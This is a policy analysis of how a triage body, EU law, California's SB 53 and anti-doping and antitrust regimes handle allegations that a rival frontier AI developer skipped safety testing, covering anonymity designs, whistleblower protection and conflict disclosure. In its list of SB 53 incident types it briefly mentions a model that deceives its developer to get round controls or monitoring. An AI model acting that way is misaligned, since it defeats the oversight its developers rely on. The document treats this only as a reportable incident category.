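| Rival's employee | Only with a professional connection to the accused developer | Yes, with the same limit | Only on behalf of a company that qualifies |
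| Former insider who now works for the rival | Yes | Yes, with the same limit | Only on behalf of a company that qualifies |

A rival developer therefore has no ordinary way to complain formally that a competitor skipped a safety evaluation. If xAI released another model without adequate testing, OpenAI could not file an Article 85 complaint about it, because testing is a duty under Article 55. It could complain about a much less serious failure, such as the Grok chatbot not telling users that they were talking to a machine.

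The exception for downstream providers unintentionally lets some competitors file complaints. Microsoft trains its own models and since 2025 has also offered Anthropic's in some of its Copilot products, so it could presumably file against Anthropic, while a developer that buys nothing from Anthropic could not. PPC Land describes the channel as being for complaints about the model underneath a company's own product, although the Commission's instructions don't say so explicitly. Requiring a purchase makes sense for some of the listed duties, since a customer knows whether it received the technical documentation it was owed. But it is a poor requirement for complaints about safety testing, because customers can see no more of a supplier's internal evaluations than competitors can, and often know less about what a serious evaluation involves.

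A rival can still write to the Commission, and officials can look into a matter on their own initiative, but none of the published procedures would apply to the letter. The restriction has some merit, since developers with large legal departments could otherwise flood the AI Office with complaints about each other. But it probably does more harm than good, because it encourages rivals to submit the same allegation through the anonymous tool, using any employee who used to work for the accused developer. The Commission could instead accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 from other model providers on the terms it already sets for downstream providers.

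### The Whistleblower Directive's scope and its test

It is a separate question whether individuals whose reports the tool accepts, or rejects, are protected by the Whistleblower Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which has covered the AI Act since August 2026. For the directive to protect them, the information must come from their work, but it may concern a current or past employer or another organisation they have had contact with through their job.

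This wider scope includes some of a rival's employees. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, and the Directive would probably cover a researcher who learned of a breach during a project like that. It probably would not cover A's analysts, who estimated B's power use, because they have had no dealings with B and the Directive is meant for work settings in which the reporter could suffer retaliation. The engineer who left B for A is much more clearly covered, as a former employee of B.

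The reasonable-grounds test requires the person to have reasonable grounds for believing that the information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. The information can include reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to. The engineer's memory of B's schedule is a reasonable ground for believing that B planned to skip the test but a weaker ground for believing that B did skip it, so a careful report would claim only that B planned to.

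Protection also depends on who receives the report. The Directive protects people who report through an internal channel or to an authority, and in some circumstances people who go public. Reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office count in the same way as reports to national authorities. Reporters are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The engineer privately telling new colleagues at A about B's schedule doesn't obviously count as any of these kinds of report. So a former insider can be sued for telling the new employer something they could safely have told the regulator.

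The Directive's protection against retaliation extends, where relevant, to companies that a reporting person works for, such as the engineer's new employer, A. If the engineer reported B to the AI Office and B responded by cancelling a contract with A, A might be able to invoke the Directive. A would have no such claim if it had filed the allegation itself, which is one more reason for the engineer to report personally.

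Two limits on this protection matter especially for frontier developers. The Directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, so a Californian on a Californian contract can use the AI Office's tool but can't rely on the Directive. In a guide for whistleblowers written before the August date, Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. A report about a skipped test on an unreleased model might therefore not be protected.

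The Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Kodama and Chen explain that developers that signed its safety chapter have promised not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if those people obtained the information through work for the developer and have reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise rules out legal action as well as dismissal, and its wording does not limit it to EU contracts or current staff.

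Because the entry test is generous, authorities need to be able to close weak reports. The Directive lets member states give them two powers to do this. After a proper assessment, an authority may close a report of a clearly minor breach. It may also close a repetitive report that adds no meaningful new information to one it has already dealt with, unless new facts or a change in the law justify another look. In both cases it must give the reporter its reasons. Member states may also let authorities deal with serious reports first when many arrive.

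These rules are for national authorities and don't bind the AI Office directly, but an AI triage body could adopt them with few changes. They would stop a rival from sending the same accusation every month, but would do little to stop it from sending ten different weak accusations, each about a serious breach, because these are neither minor nor repetitive. The body therefore also needs a minimum standard of detail for accusations from companies, like the one for downstream providers.

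### California's narrower doors

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) reserves its special protection for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

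Other employees are still protected by an older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of a violation of any state or federal law. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore report that a developer ignored its published framework. But LawAI points out that section 1102.5 doesn't protect someone who reports a serious danger when nobody has broken a law. Contractors are worse off because the legislature removed them from the new protection before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53 also has no provision for people who have left, so protection for a former insider at a rival is less certain than under the Directive.

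Members of the public have a different and smaller door. They can report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
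- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, briefly describe it, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. A skipped evaluation does not qualify, even if skipping it was reckless.

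Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit but only "may review" those from the public. From January 2027 it must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, so an unopened public report would not appear in the statistics. This is a weak arrangement for a channel that may one day receive a true and urgent warning. A better rule would require someone to read every report and would let Cal OES decide how much further to go.

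SB 53 requires the state to review incident reports "submitted by frontier developers", but it doesn't say that the incident has to involve the developer's own model. Read literally, it obliges the state to review developer A's report about an incident at developer B, but not the same report from one of A's engineers writing as a private citizen. The legislators were probably thinking of developers reporting on themselves. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a rival that suspects a breach can write to that office but can't sue for penalties itself.

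### What a reporter may expect after filing

A regime can let a party report without letting it take part in the case. UK Anti-Doping makes this distinction for individuals. Any person or organisation can be an informant, anonymously if they wish, and can expect little more than an acknowledgement, where possible. Some informants become whistleblowers, who sign an agreement and receive a named contact, advice and possibly news of the investigation.

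The UK Anti-Doping policy of July 2020 leaves that decision to the director of operations or a deputy, who weighs eight factors:

1. whether the informant made the report in good faith, on reasonable grounds and with an honest belief in it
2. whether anti-doping rules cover the alleged misconduct
3. whether it falls within the ten-year time limit
4. whether the information is relevant to the fight against doping
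5. whether it is precise enough
6. how likely it is that investigators can find supporting evidence or bring a case
7. how likely it is that the informant's identity will come out
8. whether the information is important enough to justify the risk to the informant and their family

An athlete who would gain from a rival's ban isn't excluded, although a hostile motive might count against good faith. Disregarding motive, as the Directive does, is safer here because screeners can check a document far more easily than a state of mind. The conditions attached to whistleblower status are the most useful part for AI. A whistleblower must keep the matter strictly confidential and get approval before doing anything connected with the investigation, and a breach of confidentiality ends the agreement. An AI triage body could offer the same terms to an engineer who has moved to a rival. The engineer would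 get a contact and some news of the case in return for promising not to pass any of it to the new employer.

EU antitrust law grants a comparable status to companies. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs the European Commission's antitrust procedures, a formal complainant has to show a legitimate interest. The Commission's guidance accepts companies that operate in the market concerned, or whose interests the alleged conduct is likely to harm directly, so being a competitor is normally enough. The Commission may reject the complaint as a low priority, but it has to explain why, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. People without a legitimate interest can still send in information, which the Commission may use as it likes.

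An AI regime could borrow from EU antitrust law the idea that commercial harm is a proper reason to complain. A developer that delays its own model for a test has a legitimate interest in whether its rivals delay theirs. But the rights that antitrust law gives complainants go too far for an AI regime. A formal complainant usually receives a version of the European Commission's charges with the business secrets removed, and even that version could reveal a rival's training plans.

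Anti-doping rules are stricter with competitors once a decision has been made. The 2021 World Anti-Doping Code lists who may appeal in cases from international competition: the athlete concerned, the other party to the case, the relevant international federation and national anti-doping bodies, the Olympic or Paralympic committee when its Games are affected, and WADA. Rival athletes are not on the list, even if they finished fourth and could gain a medal from a disqualification. A revised Code takes effect on 1 January 2027 and would be the better text for anyone copying the rule.

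The same division would suit competitor-sourced allegations. A rival may report, and may come back with new facts, but may not appeal, because an appeal would give it a second chance to tie up the accused developer and a reason to demand the file. But nobody has a stronger motive than the rival to notice a wrongly closed case, so the independent panel with power to reopen closed reports becomes more important. The panel should review rivals' complaints without waiting for a request.

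### The channel for Developer A

A should file its complaint with the independent triage body, in its own name, on the track for companies. The duty to run the test comes from an agreement that both developers signed, and the triage body exists to receive reports that the agreement has been breached. The EU routes are poorly suited to this complaint because A can't use the whistleblower tool, the Article 85 tool doesn't cover duties to test models, and the Article 89(2) route is closed unless A is also a downstream provider.

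The complaint should contain what A can vouch for itself: its power estimate, the method behind it and the clause that B may have broken. The engineer should report separately, as an insider, and talk to the screeners directly. Otherwise the body learns about B's schedule secondhand from the company that would gain most from a halt, and B's plans end up in A's files. A has already put the engineer's recollections into the complaint of 20 March. The body should ask A to withdraw that part and then invite the engineer to give an account under a confidentiality agreement like UK Anti-Doping's.

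The agreement between the developers has to make it safe for staff to report to the triage body. LawAI explains that American federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A private triage body is neither a government official nor a lawyer, and breaking a promise to a competitor is not necessarily a violation of law. Each developer should therefore promise in advance not to sue current or former staff who report to the body in confidence and on reasonable grounds.

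If B's published safety framework requires the same test, B may have broken the law as well as the agreement. The engineer could then also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, after taking legal advice on whether the Directive applies, and A could write to California's Attorney General. Neither step replaces the report to the triage body, which can ask B for a dated test record while the regulators decide whether they have jurisdiction.

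If the body closes the case, A can't appeal. But A can file again if, for example, B releases the model in the summer and its system card dates the monitoring test to April, a month after the run began. The body should not dismiss that complaint as repetitive.

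## Choosing between named, confidential and anonymous reports

The engineer who left Developer B for Developer A has good reasons to want secrecy. B could sue over the old confidentiality agreement, and other developers may not want to hire someone who has reported an employer. Few people in that position will talk to a triage body that passes on their names. But secrecy also helps a rival that wants to hurt B while hiding its own involvement, and a reporter nobody can identify can lie at little risk.

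The drawbacks of secrecy depend on who is kept from knowing the reporter's identity. The triage body knows who wrote a confidential report, but nobody else does, including the accused developer. With an anonymous report, even the triage body doesn't know. A confidential report already protects the engineer from B, and it lets the screeners see that the engineer now works for A. It can't protect the engineer from the triage body itself, which may leak the name, receive a court order to disclose it, or employ a screener with friends at B.

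Good legal protection makes anonymity less necessary. When the AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, the European Commission warned users that they had no legal protection if an employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement (quoted by Creatives Unite). Anonymity was then their main defence. The EU Whistleblower Directive has since given them legal protection, but only if their contracts come under EU law.

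### Six ways to file a report

A **named complaint** is signed, and the accused developer can learn who signed it. The AI Office's two complaint routes work this way because, PPC Land reports, the Commission needs a name to assess whether the complainant has standing. Named complaints suit companies such as Developer A, which, unlike employees, can't be fired for complaining. However, a rival that wants to stay hidden can ask a friendly campaign group to sign instead.

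For a **confidential report**, the triage body checks the reporter's identity, stores the name apart from the report and lets only a few people connect the two. Screeners can call the reporter, ask who is paying their legal bills and look up their current employer. The International Testing Agency prefers this form to an anonymous one because it allows fuller conversations and feedback to the reporter on an investigation, though it has the weakness of creating a list of names.

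An **anonymous two-way mailbox** avoids such a list. At the International Testing Agency, the reporter fills in a web form, chooses a password and receives a case number. The agency's experts leave questions in the mailbox, and the reporter logs in later to answer them. The European Commission says the AI Office's tool for people with a professional connection to a developer has a similar inbox. A new triage body could buy such a system. EQS, a compliance software company, supplies the International Testing Agency's online platform, and PPC Land found EQS's copyright notice on the AI Office's complaint form.

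A mailbox works only if the reporter comes back. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the reporting systems the company sells to employers, gives a median follow-up rate of 31% for anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% the year before but below the 2019 peak of 36%. So in a typical organisation, about two in three anonymous reporters never return to answer the screeners' questions. Screeners can ask those who do return whether they work for a rival, but can't check the reply. The content of a report may give some hints, since internal file names suggest an insider and an estimate of power use suggests an outsider.

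Whistleblowers who want an award from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can report anonymously only through a lawyer. Awards are between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects in large cases. The reporter signs a form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who verifies the reporter's identity, reviews the form and submits the information without the name. The reporter must also irrevocably agree that the lawyer will hand over the signed original within seven days if the SEC requests it because it suspects the reporter knowingly lied. The SEC also learns the name before it pays an award.

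This arrangement is clever because it hides honest reporters for as long as the case lasts but doesn't guarantee liars the same protection. It has a gap for competitor-sourced allegations, because the lawyer may know that a rival is paying the fees and has no duty to disclose it. An AI triage body could require the lawyer to certify who employs the reporter and who is paying for the legal work. The body would also have to fund some lawyers itself. American whistleblowers often pay their lawyers out of the award, and if an AI regime offers no awards, the reporters who can most easily afford a lawyer will be those backed by a rival.

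**A third party, such as a notary, university or non-profit, can hold the reporter's identity instead.** The holder checks the reporter's passport and employment history and answers a few agreed questions for the triage body, such as whether the reporter has worked for another frontier developer in the past two years. It releases the name only under conditions set beforehand. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses a related design for victims of sexual assault, in which it stores their accounts and acts when two people name the same attacker. In AI, a second report would be a poor trigger for releasing the name because a rival could arrange both reports. A safer trigger would be an independent panel's ruling that the reporter knowingly lied.

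The holder can also encrypt the name and split the key among several organisations, so that nobody has to trust a single one. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and three organisations each receive one point on the line. Any two can draw the line and find the key. One alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

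Finally, **a cryptographic proof** can show that an anonymous reporter belongs to a group, such as B's staff. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed the ring signature for this purpose in 2001. Suppose that each of B's 800 engineers has a public key, which anyone can look up, and a private key, which only that engineer holds. The public key defines a function that turns a number *x* into a number *y*. Anyone can calculate *y* from *x*, but only the holder of the private key can get from *y* back to *x*. To sign a report, the reporter takes three steps:

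1. Pick a random *x* for each of the other 799 engineers and calculate the matching *y* with that engineer's public key.
2. Put the 799 results into an equation that links all 800 values of *y* and depends on the text of the report, and solve it for the missing *y*.
3. Use the reporter's own private key to find the *x* that produces the missing *y*.

The signature consists mainly of the 800 values of *x*. A screener computes each *y* from its *x* and checks that the equation holds. It will hold only if somebody used one of the 800 private keys, but the list doesn't show which one. The other 799 engineers don't have to agree to the signature or even know about it.

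Few companies publish a list of keys for their staff, but a related technique has worked without one in StealthNote, a web application that appeared around the start of 2025. It lets people post anonymously as members of their company. The user signs in with a Google work account, and their browser then proves that Google has confirmed an email address at that company, without revealing the address. The sign-in itself may leave a record that the employer's administrators can read. The Guardian's news app hides a different trace, the connection between a source and a journalist. Since June 2025, every copy of the app has regularly sent similar encrypted messages, so someone watching the network can't tell which readers are writing to a reporter.

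Unlike an ordinary mailbox, proof of membership would stop one of A's analysts from posing as an insider at B. It wouldn't expose a real insider whom A is paying. The engineer in the hypothetical case lost access to B's work account in February, so they could use it only with a list of keys from before then. One variant, a linkable ring signature, shows when two reports come from the same person, which prevents one employee from posing as several. Another, a group signature, lets a designated manager identify the signer, which makes a penalty possible but requires reporters to trust the manager.

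| Design | Can the triage body ask questions? | Can it detect a rival's involvement? | Can it penalise a liar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named complaint | Yes | Yes, unless someone else signs for the rival | Yes |
| Confidential report | Yes | Often, by checking employment and payments | Yes |
| Anonymous mailbox | Only if the reporter returns | Rarely | No |
| Report through a lawyer | Yes, through the lawyer | Only if the lawyer has to certify it | Yes, after obtaining the signed form |
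| Identity held by a third party | Yes, through the holder | Often, if the holder checks for it | Yes, once the conditions are met |
| Ring signature | Only with a mailbox attached | It excludes outsiders but not paid insiders | No |

### What the hotline figures show

Nobody has comparable figures for reports about AI developers, so the best evidence comes from workplace reports. NAVEX's benchmark covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. It excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports and takes the median of the organisations' rates, so large organisations count no more than small ones. The median substantiation rate was 44%, including reports that proved only partly true. It was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones, and NAVEX notes that both figures have changed little in three years.

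A screener who expects anonymous reports to be mostly spite should find 34% high. Closing them all unread would discard many true allegations, particularly since people often choose to report anonymously. In NAVEX's median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, and Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, puts the share at 56% of its cases. The share across all of NAVEX's reports was lower. Weighting its anonymity rates for the 24 types of report by volume gives only about 28%, probably because large organisations receive most of the reports and a smaller share of theirs are anonymous.

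Reports from third parties such as suppliers and customers are the benchmark's closest equivalent to reports from a rival. They made up about a tenth of the total, and the median organisation substantiated 33% of them, compared with 43% of employех' reports. Third parties were also less likely than employees to report anonymously (45% against 58%). But a supplier normally wants to keep selling to the accused organisation and does not share a competitor's interest in taking its customers.

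*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyses 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers and counts tips from competitors separately. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21%, vendors 11% and competitors 2%, while 14% were anonymous. Competitors therefore exposed less than 1% of the frauds, or roughly 20 cases.

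Rivals can still be useful sources. A competitor seldom sees an accounts clerk forging invoices at another company, but a frontier developer can often tell from its own experience that a rival's safety test was implausibly quick. Competitors' true share may also be higher than 2%, because a competitor who withheld its name would appear among the anonymous tips and an employee whom a competitor had encouraged would appear among the employees. The figures also don't measure how often competitors lie, because ACFE's members submitted fraud cases they had investigated, and a false tip that led nowhere would not be among them.

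Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This favours the view that reports help managers fix problems early over the view that companies with more reports simply have more problems.

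The study offers only limited guidance on competitors' allegations. It shows an association, which may arise because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Its data came from NAVEX, so it is not independent of the benchmark, and the researchers could not read what reporters had written. Of the reporters who stated their connection to the company, 92% were employees. Most reports (54.9%) concerned matters such as discrimination and harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting.

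Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, warn that a large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that a company has more problems. A triage body should be at least as careful about counting reports against a frontier developer. Ten reports about a developer could come from ten worried employees, a culture that encourages people to speak up, or one rival using ten email addresses.

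### How selection distorts the figures

Much of the gap between 50% and 34% could come from the subjects that people report anonymously, rather than from an effect of anonymity on truthfulness. In NAVEX's data, only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 74% of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32% of the total. A privacy breach usually leaves records, while the evidence of discrimination is often one person's word against another's.

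Suppose an organisation receives 100 privacy reports and 100 discrimination reports, and within each subject anonymous reports prove true as often as named ones. The anonymous group contains 8 privacy reports and 40 discrimination reports, and about 19 of the 48 (39%) prove true. The named group contains 92 and 60, and about 87 of the 152 (57%) prove true. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of subjects. The example shows how large such a gap can be, but it doesn't explain NAVEX's actual gap, which compares medians across thousands of organisations.

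Comparing web reports with hotline calls also suggests that anonymity is not the main cause of unreliable reports. In the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of hotline calls, yet web reports had a higher substantiation rate (39% against 33%).

NAVEX's figures may also overstate how often anonymous reports are substantiated, because they leave out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous cases probably end that way more often, since so many reporters never return. If investigators close 30 of 100 anonymous reports this way and substantiate 34% of the other 70, only about 24 of the original 100 have led to a confirmed problem. But an investigator who expects anonymous reports to be false may do less work on them and so confirm fewer.

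Selection affects second-hand reports too, which matters because much of what a rival's staff know is hearsay. In NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch considers second-hand reports more credible than he and others had previously thought. NAVEX's *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* suggests this is because people tend to report minor grievances, such as a broken thermostat, first-hand and more serious matters, such as a colleague's possible embezzlement, second-hand. Hearsay about a colleague is still very different from hearsay about another company.

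A triage body shouldn't take 34% as the chance that an anonymous report about a frontier developer is true, partly because hotline reporters, unlike rivals, rarely gain market share when an investigation starts. The figures do justify reading every anonymous report and checking those that include verifiable details.

### What the accused developer may learn

Before anyone penalises B, it has a strong claim to know what the allegation is and what evidence supports it. B will also want to know who made the allegation, but its claim to that is much weaker.

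The EU Whistleblower Directive gives the accused, which can be a company, the rights of defence, including the right to be heard and the right to see its file. It also requires authorities to keep the identity of the accused confidential during an investigation. This protects an accused company from a rival that is more interested in publicity than in the outcome.

Article 16 of the Directive gives reporters stronger protection. An authority may not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff who handle the report unless the reporter explicitly consents. The ban also covers any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the identity. An authority may disclose without consent only when EU or national law imposes a necessary and proportionate duty to do so in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings, for example to protect the rights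 of defence. It must normally warn the reporter beforehand and explain its reasons in writing.

The Directive is more cautious about anonymous reports, letting each member state decide whether authorities must accept them and follow them up. But if an anonymous reporter is later identified and meets the ordinary conditions for protection, the Directive protects them from retaliation like any other reporter.

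For AI models, a separate EU regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 governs the accused developer's side of the case. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text, which covers access to the file, written observations and the protection of confidential information. According to the recitals published by the European Commission, a developer must be able to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings and supply its own evidence before the Commission fines it. The Commission can investigate before it opens formal proceedings, so a developer has a right to respond once there are findings, but no general right to learn about a report on the day it arrives.

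Removing a reporter's name from the file may not be enough to hide their identity. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission about the company's anti-competitive practices in the vitamin market and asked it to keep his identity secret. The Commission later gave Roche copies of internal documents from which the company could identify him as the source. Swiss police arrested Adams at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for damages but halved them, partly because Adams had not warned officials that the documents could identify him. A triage body should therefore ask the reporter which details could identify them before it shows anything to the accused developer. It can ask a confidential reporter, but an anonymous one will see the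 question only if they check the mailbox.

Developer B could identify the source even more easily than Roche did. Perhaps 30 people saw the internal schedule, and B knows that one of them now works for A. If the triage body tells B that A has complained, B will guess the engineer's name within minutes. A signed its complaint and may not mind B knowing about it, but the body should still withhold A's name at first to protect the engineer.

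The triage body can also avoid singling out B in its first request. It could ask B and four other developers to each list their training runs above the agreed size since 1 January, with the date of each monitoring test. B then can't be sure that anyone has accused it. The four innocent companies also have to answer, which takes some work, but not much if they keep such records anyway. The agreement between the developers would have to allow routine checks of this kind.

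If B's own records show that it skipped the test, the case can rest on those records. B can contest them in full without knowing who prompted the request, and A's motives no longer matter. If the case instead depends on the engineer's memory, B has a fair claim to question that memory and to know that the engineer received shares in A. The body should then ask the engineer for permission to disclose their name and, if the engineer refuses, drop that evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has long been wary of criminal convictions that rest mainly on anonymous witnesses. The same worry about untested evidence applies to a penalty against an AI developer, even though it isn't a criminal conviction.

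### A conflict in anti-doping over naming liars

Anti-doping bodies disagree about whether to keep a reporter's identity secret if the reporter lies. The International Testing Agency's policy of September 2023 allows it to reveal a reporter's identity outside the agency if the reporter has agreed in writing, the law requires it, or the report was malicious or knowingly false. In the last case, the reporter loses all protection under the policy. The agency will then, where appropriate, give the reporter's name to third parties that need to know it, and will try to tell the reporter about the disclosure. The stated purpose is to stop those third parties from pursuing false information.

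Article 4.2.5 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Intelligence and Investigations* (2025), which applies from 1 January 2027, forbids anti-doping organisations from disclosing or confirming a confidential source's identity unless the law requires it or the source has given informed written consent. The article makes no exception for sources who lie. The definition of a source also includes them, since it covers any person who has disclosed information to an anti-doping organisation, including raw and unverified information.

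The 2023 policy commits the International Testing Agency to following the World Anti-Doping Agency's standards, so the policy's third exception must be changed or dropped before 2027. The International Testing Agency could argue that a source who loses protection for lying is no longer a confidential source, but that argument would let any organisation avoid Article 4.2.5 by rewriting its own policy.

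Article 5.4.2 of the new standard obliges organisations to pursue athletes and support staff who fail to cooperate with an investigation, for instance by giving false information, if this may amount to a doping violation such as tampering. An organisation probably could not bring such a case against an informant without revealing to somebody that the person was the informant. The duty to pursue such cases comes from the rules of sport, which are not in themselves law, although some countries have written them into statute.

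The World Anti-Doping Agency has the better rule on the main point. An organisation that has passed on false information can correct it without naming the author, so the International Testing Agency's stated purpose doesn't require disclosure. The word "malicious" is also dangerous because it could cover an athlete who truthfully reports a hated rival, or an engineer who truthfully reports a developer they left on bad terms. People like these will stay silent if an official can later withdraw the promise of secrecy because of their motives.

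An AI triage body could keep its promise of confidentiality and still hold liars accountable by getting reporters' consent in advance. Before accepting a confidential report, it could ask the reporter to sign a short, separate statement allowing it to release their name if an independent panel, after hearing the reporter, finds that they knew the report was untrue. The statement would list who may receive the name and would not mention malice. This is close to the SEC's rule and would probably satisfy Article 4.2.5, as long as the reporter reads and understands the statement. A line deep in a website's terms of use would be unlikely to count as informed consent.

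With that statement in place, confidential reporting is the best default for individuals. Companies should always give the triage body their names. The body should keep an anonymous mailbox for people who won't otherwise come forward, and treat what arrives there as leads to check, never as proof. People who fear the triage body more than the developer should be able to report through a lawyer or a third party that holds their identity. Ring signatures are worth testing alongside the mailbox once developers or others maintain suitable lists of keys.

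The engineer should report confidentially. An anonymous report would offer little extra protection, since B can already guess who knew about the schedule and now works for A. It would also keep the screeners from asking who else at B would know whether the test took place, which is the most useful follow-up question.

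## Asking reporters to disclose conflicts of interest

The engineer who left Developer B owns shares in Developer A and would gain if B had to halt its training. The EU Whistleblower Directive states in recital 32 that reporters' motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection", so the shares don't affect whether the law protects the engineer. But a screener should consider them when deciding how far to trust the engineer's memory.

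Both views are right, because one concerns whether B may punish the engineer for reporting and the other concerns how much checking the allegation needs before the triage body acts on it. A former employee who is honest but mistaken can deserve full protection from punishment even if the triage body should put very little trust in their account.

If reporters lost their protection for having a bad motive, accused developers would always look for one, and would often find it in people who had quarrelled with their managers. The Directive's reasonable-grounds test concerns only what the reporter believed about the breach, so an engineer who truthfully reported a skipped test but hid that A had paid them would probably still be protected. The triage body could still penalise the engineer for lying about the payment.

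The Directive does little for a company that files its own complaint, so A's commercial interest matters only for credibility. It also excludes informants whom the authorities have registered and reward, but it does not exclude people whom a rival pays.

### When a rival's interest matters

Suppose A tells the triage body that B has committed a serious breach but offers nothing that anyone can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of message, in which a well-informed sender wants something different from the person who has to act. They found that the sender can convey only broad categories, and that messages are more informative when the two have similar interests.

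For example, suppose the seriousness of a breach is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The triage body wants a response that matches the seriousness, and A wants one that is 0.1 higher. A can't credibly give an exact figure, because it would always add something and the body would learn to subtract it. But A can credibly call a breach "minor" below 0.3 and "serious" above 0.3. The body then responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, A would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so A has no reason to lie about which side of the cutoff a breach falls on. If A wants a response at least 0.25 above the right one, no such cutoff exists and the body learns nothing from A's report.

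A rival that wants B halted whatever B has done is well past that point. Its unsupported statements are credible only when they go against its own interest, for example if A told the body that B's test did take place.

A document confirmed to be genuine, such as a dated log, or a test that others can repeat proves as much coming from A as from a neutral source. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied decision makers who receive only verifiable information. A sophisticated one, who knows what evidence is likely to exist and what the source wants, may not need a second source. If A submits only the first three pages of a five-page log, the body can assume that the other two help B, since A would otherwise have included them. The body can't draw that conclusion if it doesn't know the log has five pages.

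A rival can mislead without making a false statement. Suppose company A's analysts check company B for 20 signs of a skipped test, such as power use, hiring and release dates, and each sign has a 5% chance of looking suspicious at a company that ran the test. If the signs are independent, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is about 64% even if B ran the test. A can then report the suspicious sign accurately and leave out the signs that looked normal. A can also hold a true report until the week before B's next launch, or report B but not a supplier that skipped the same test.

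B may not supply what A omits, although Milgrom and Roberts found that strongly opposed interests make the decision maker's job easier. In the model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), each side has its own evidence, which it can hide but can't fake. If revealing evidence takes lawyers' time or exposes secrets, each side reveals less when it expects the other to speak. B expects A's evidence, on average, to move the body's opinion closer to what B already believes, so B loses less by staying silent. As a result, the body can end up worse informed than it would have been with one source.

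The effect reverses if hiding evidence is expensive. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. An AI regime should penalise B for withholding test records the triage body requested, and A for leaving out evidence required on the disclosure form.

### The disclosure form

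The form should ask about the reporter's stake in the outcome and the history of the evidence. The last two questions below cover selection and timing, which a list of jobs and shares would not cover.

| Question | Company | Confidential reporter | Anonymous reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs you now, and who has employed you in the past three years? | Compulsory for anyone who supplied evidence | Compulsory | Optional: have you worked for another frontier developer? |
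| Have you sought or received a job offer from another frontier developer in the past year? | Compulsory: have you offered a job to anyone who supplied evidence? | Compulsory | Optional, yes or no |
| Do you have shares, options or bets on the share price of any frontier developer? | Compulsory | Compulsory, in broad bands | Optional, yes or no |
| Has anyone paid you, promised you anything or covered your costs in connection with this report? | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, yes or no |
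| Are you in a legal dispute with the accused developer, or do you expect one? | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not asked |
| Who helped you prepare the report or suggested that you file it? | Compulsory, with names | Compulsory | Optional, by role |
| How did you get each piece of evidence? | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, in general terms |
| Has anyone at another frontier developer seen the report or the evidence? | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, yes or no |
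| What relevant evidence have you left out? | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| When did you learn of this, and why are you reporting it now? | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |

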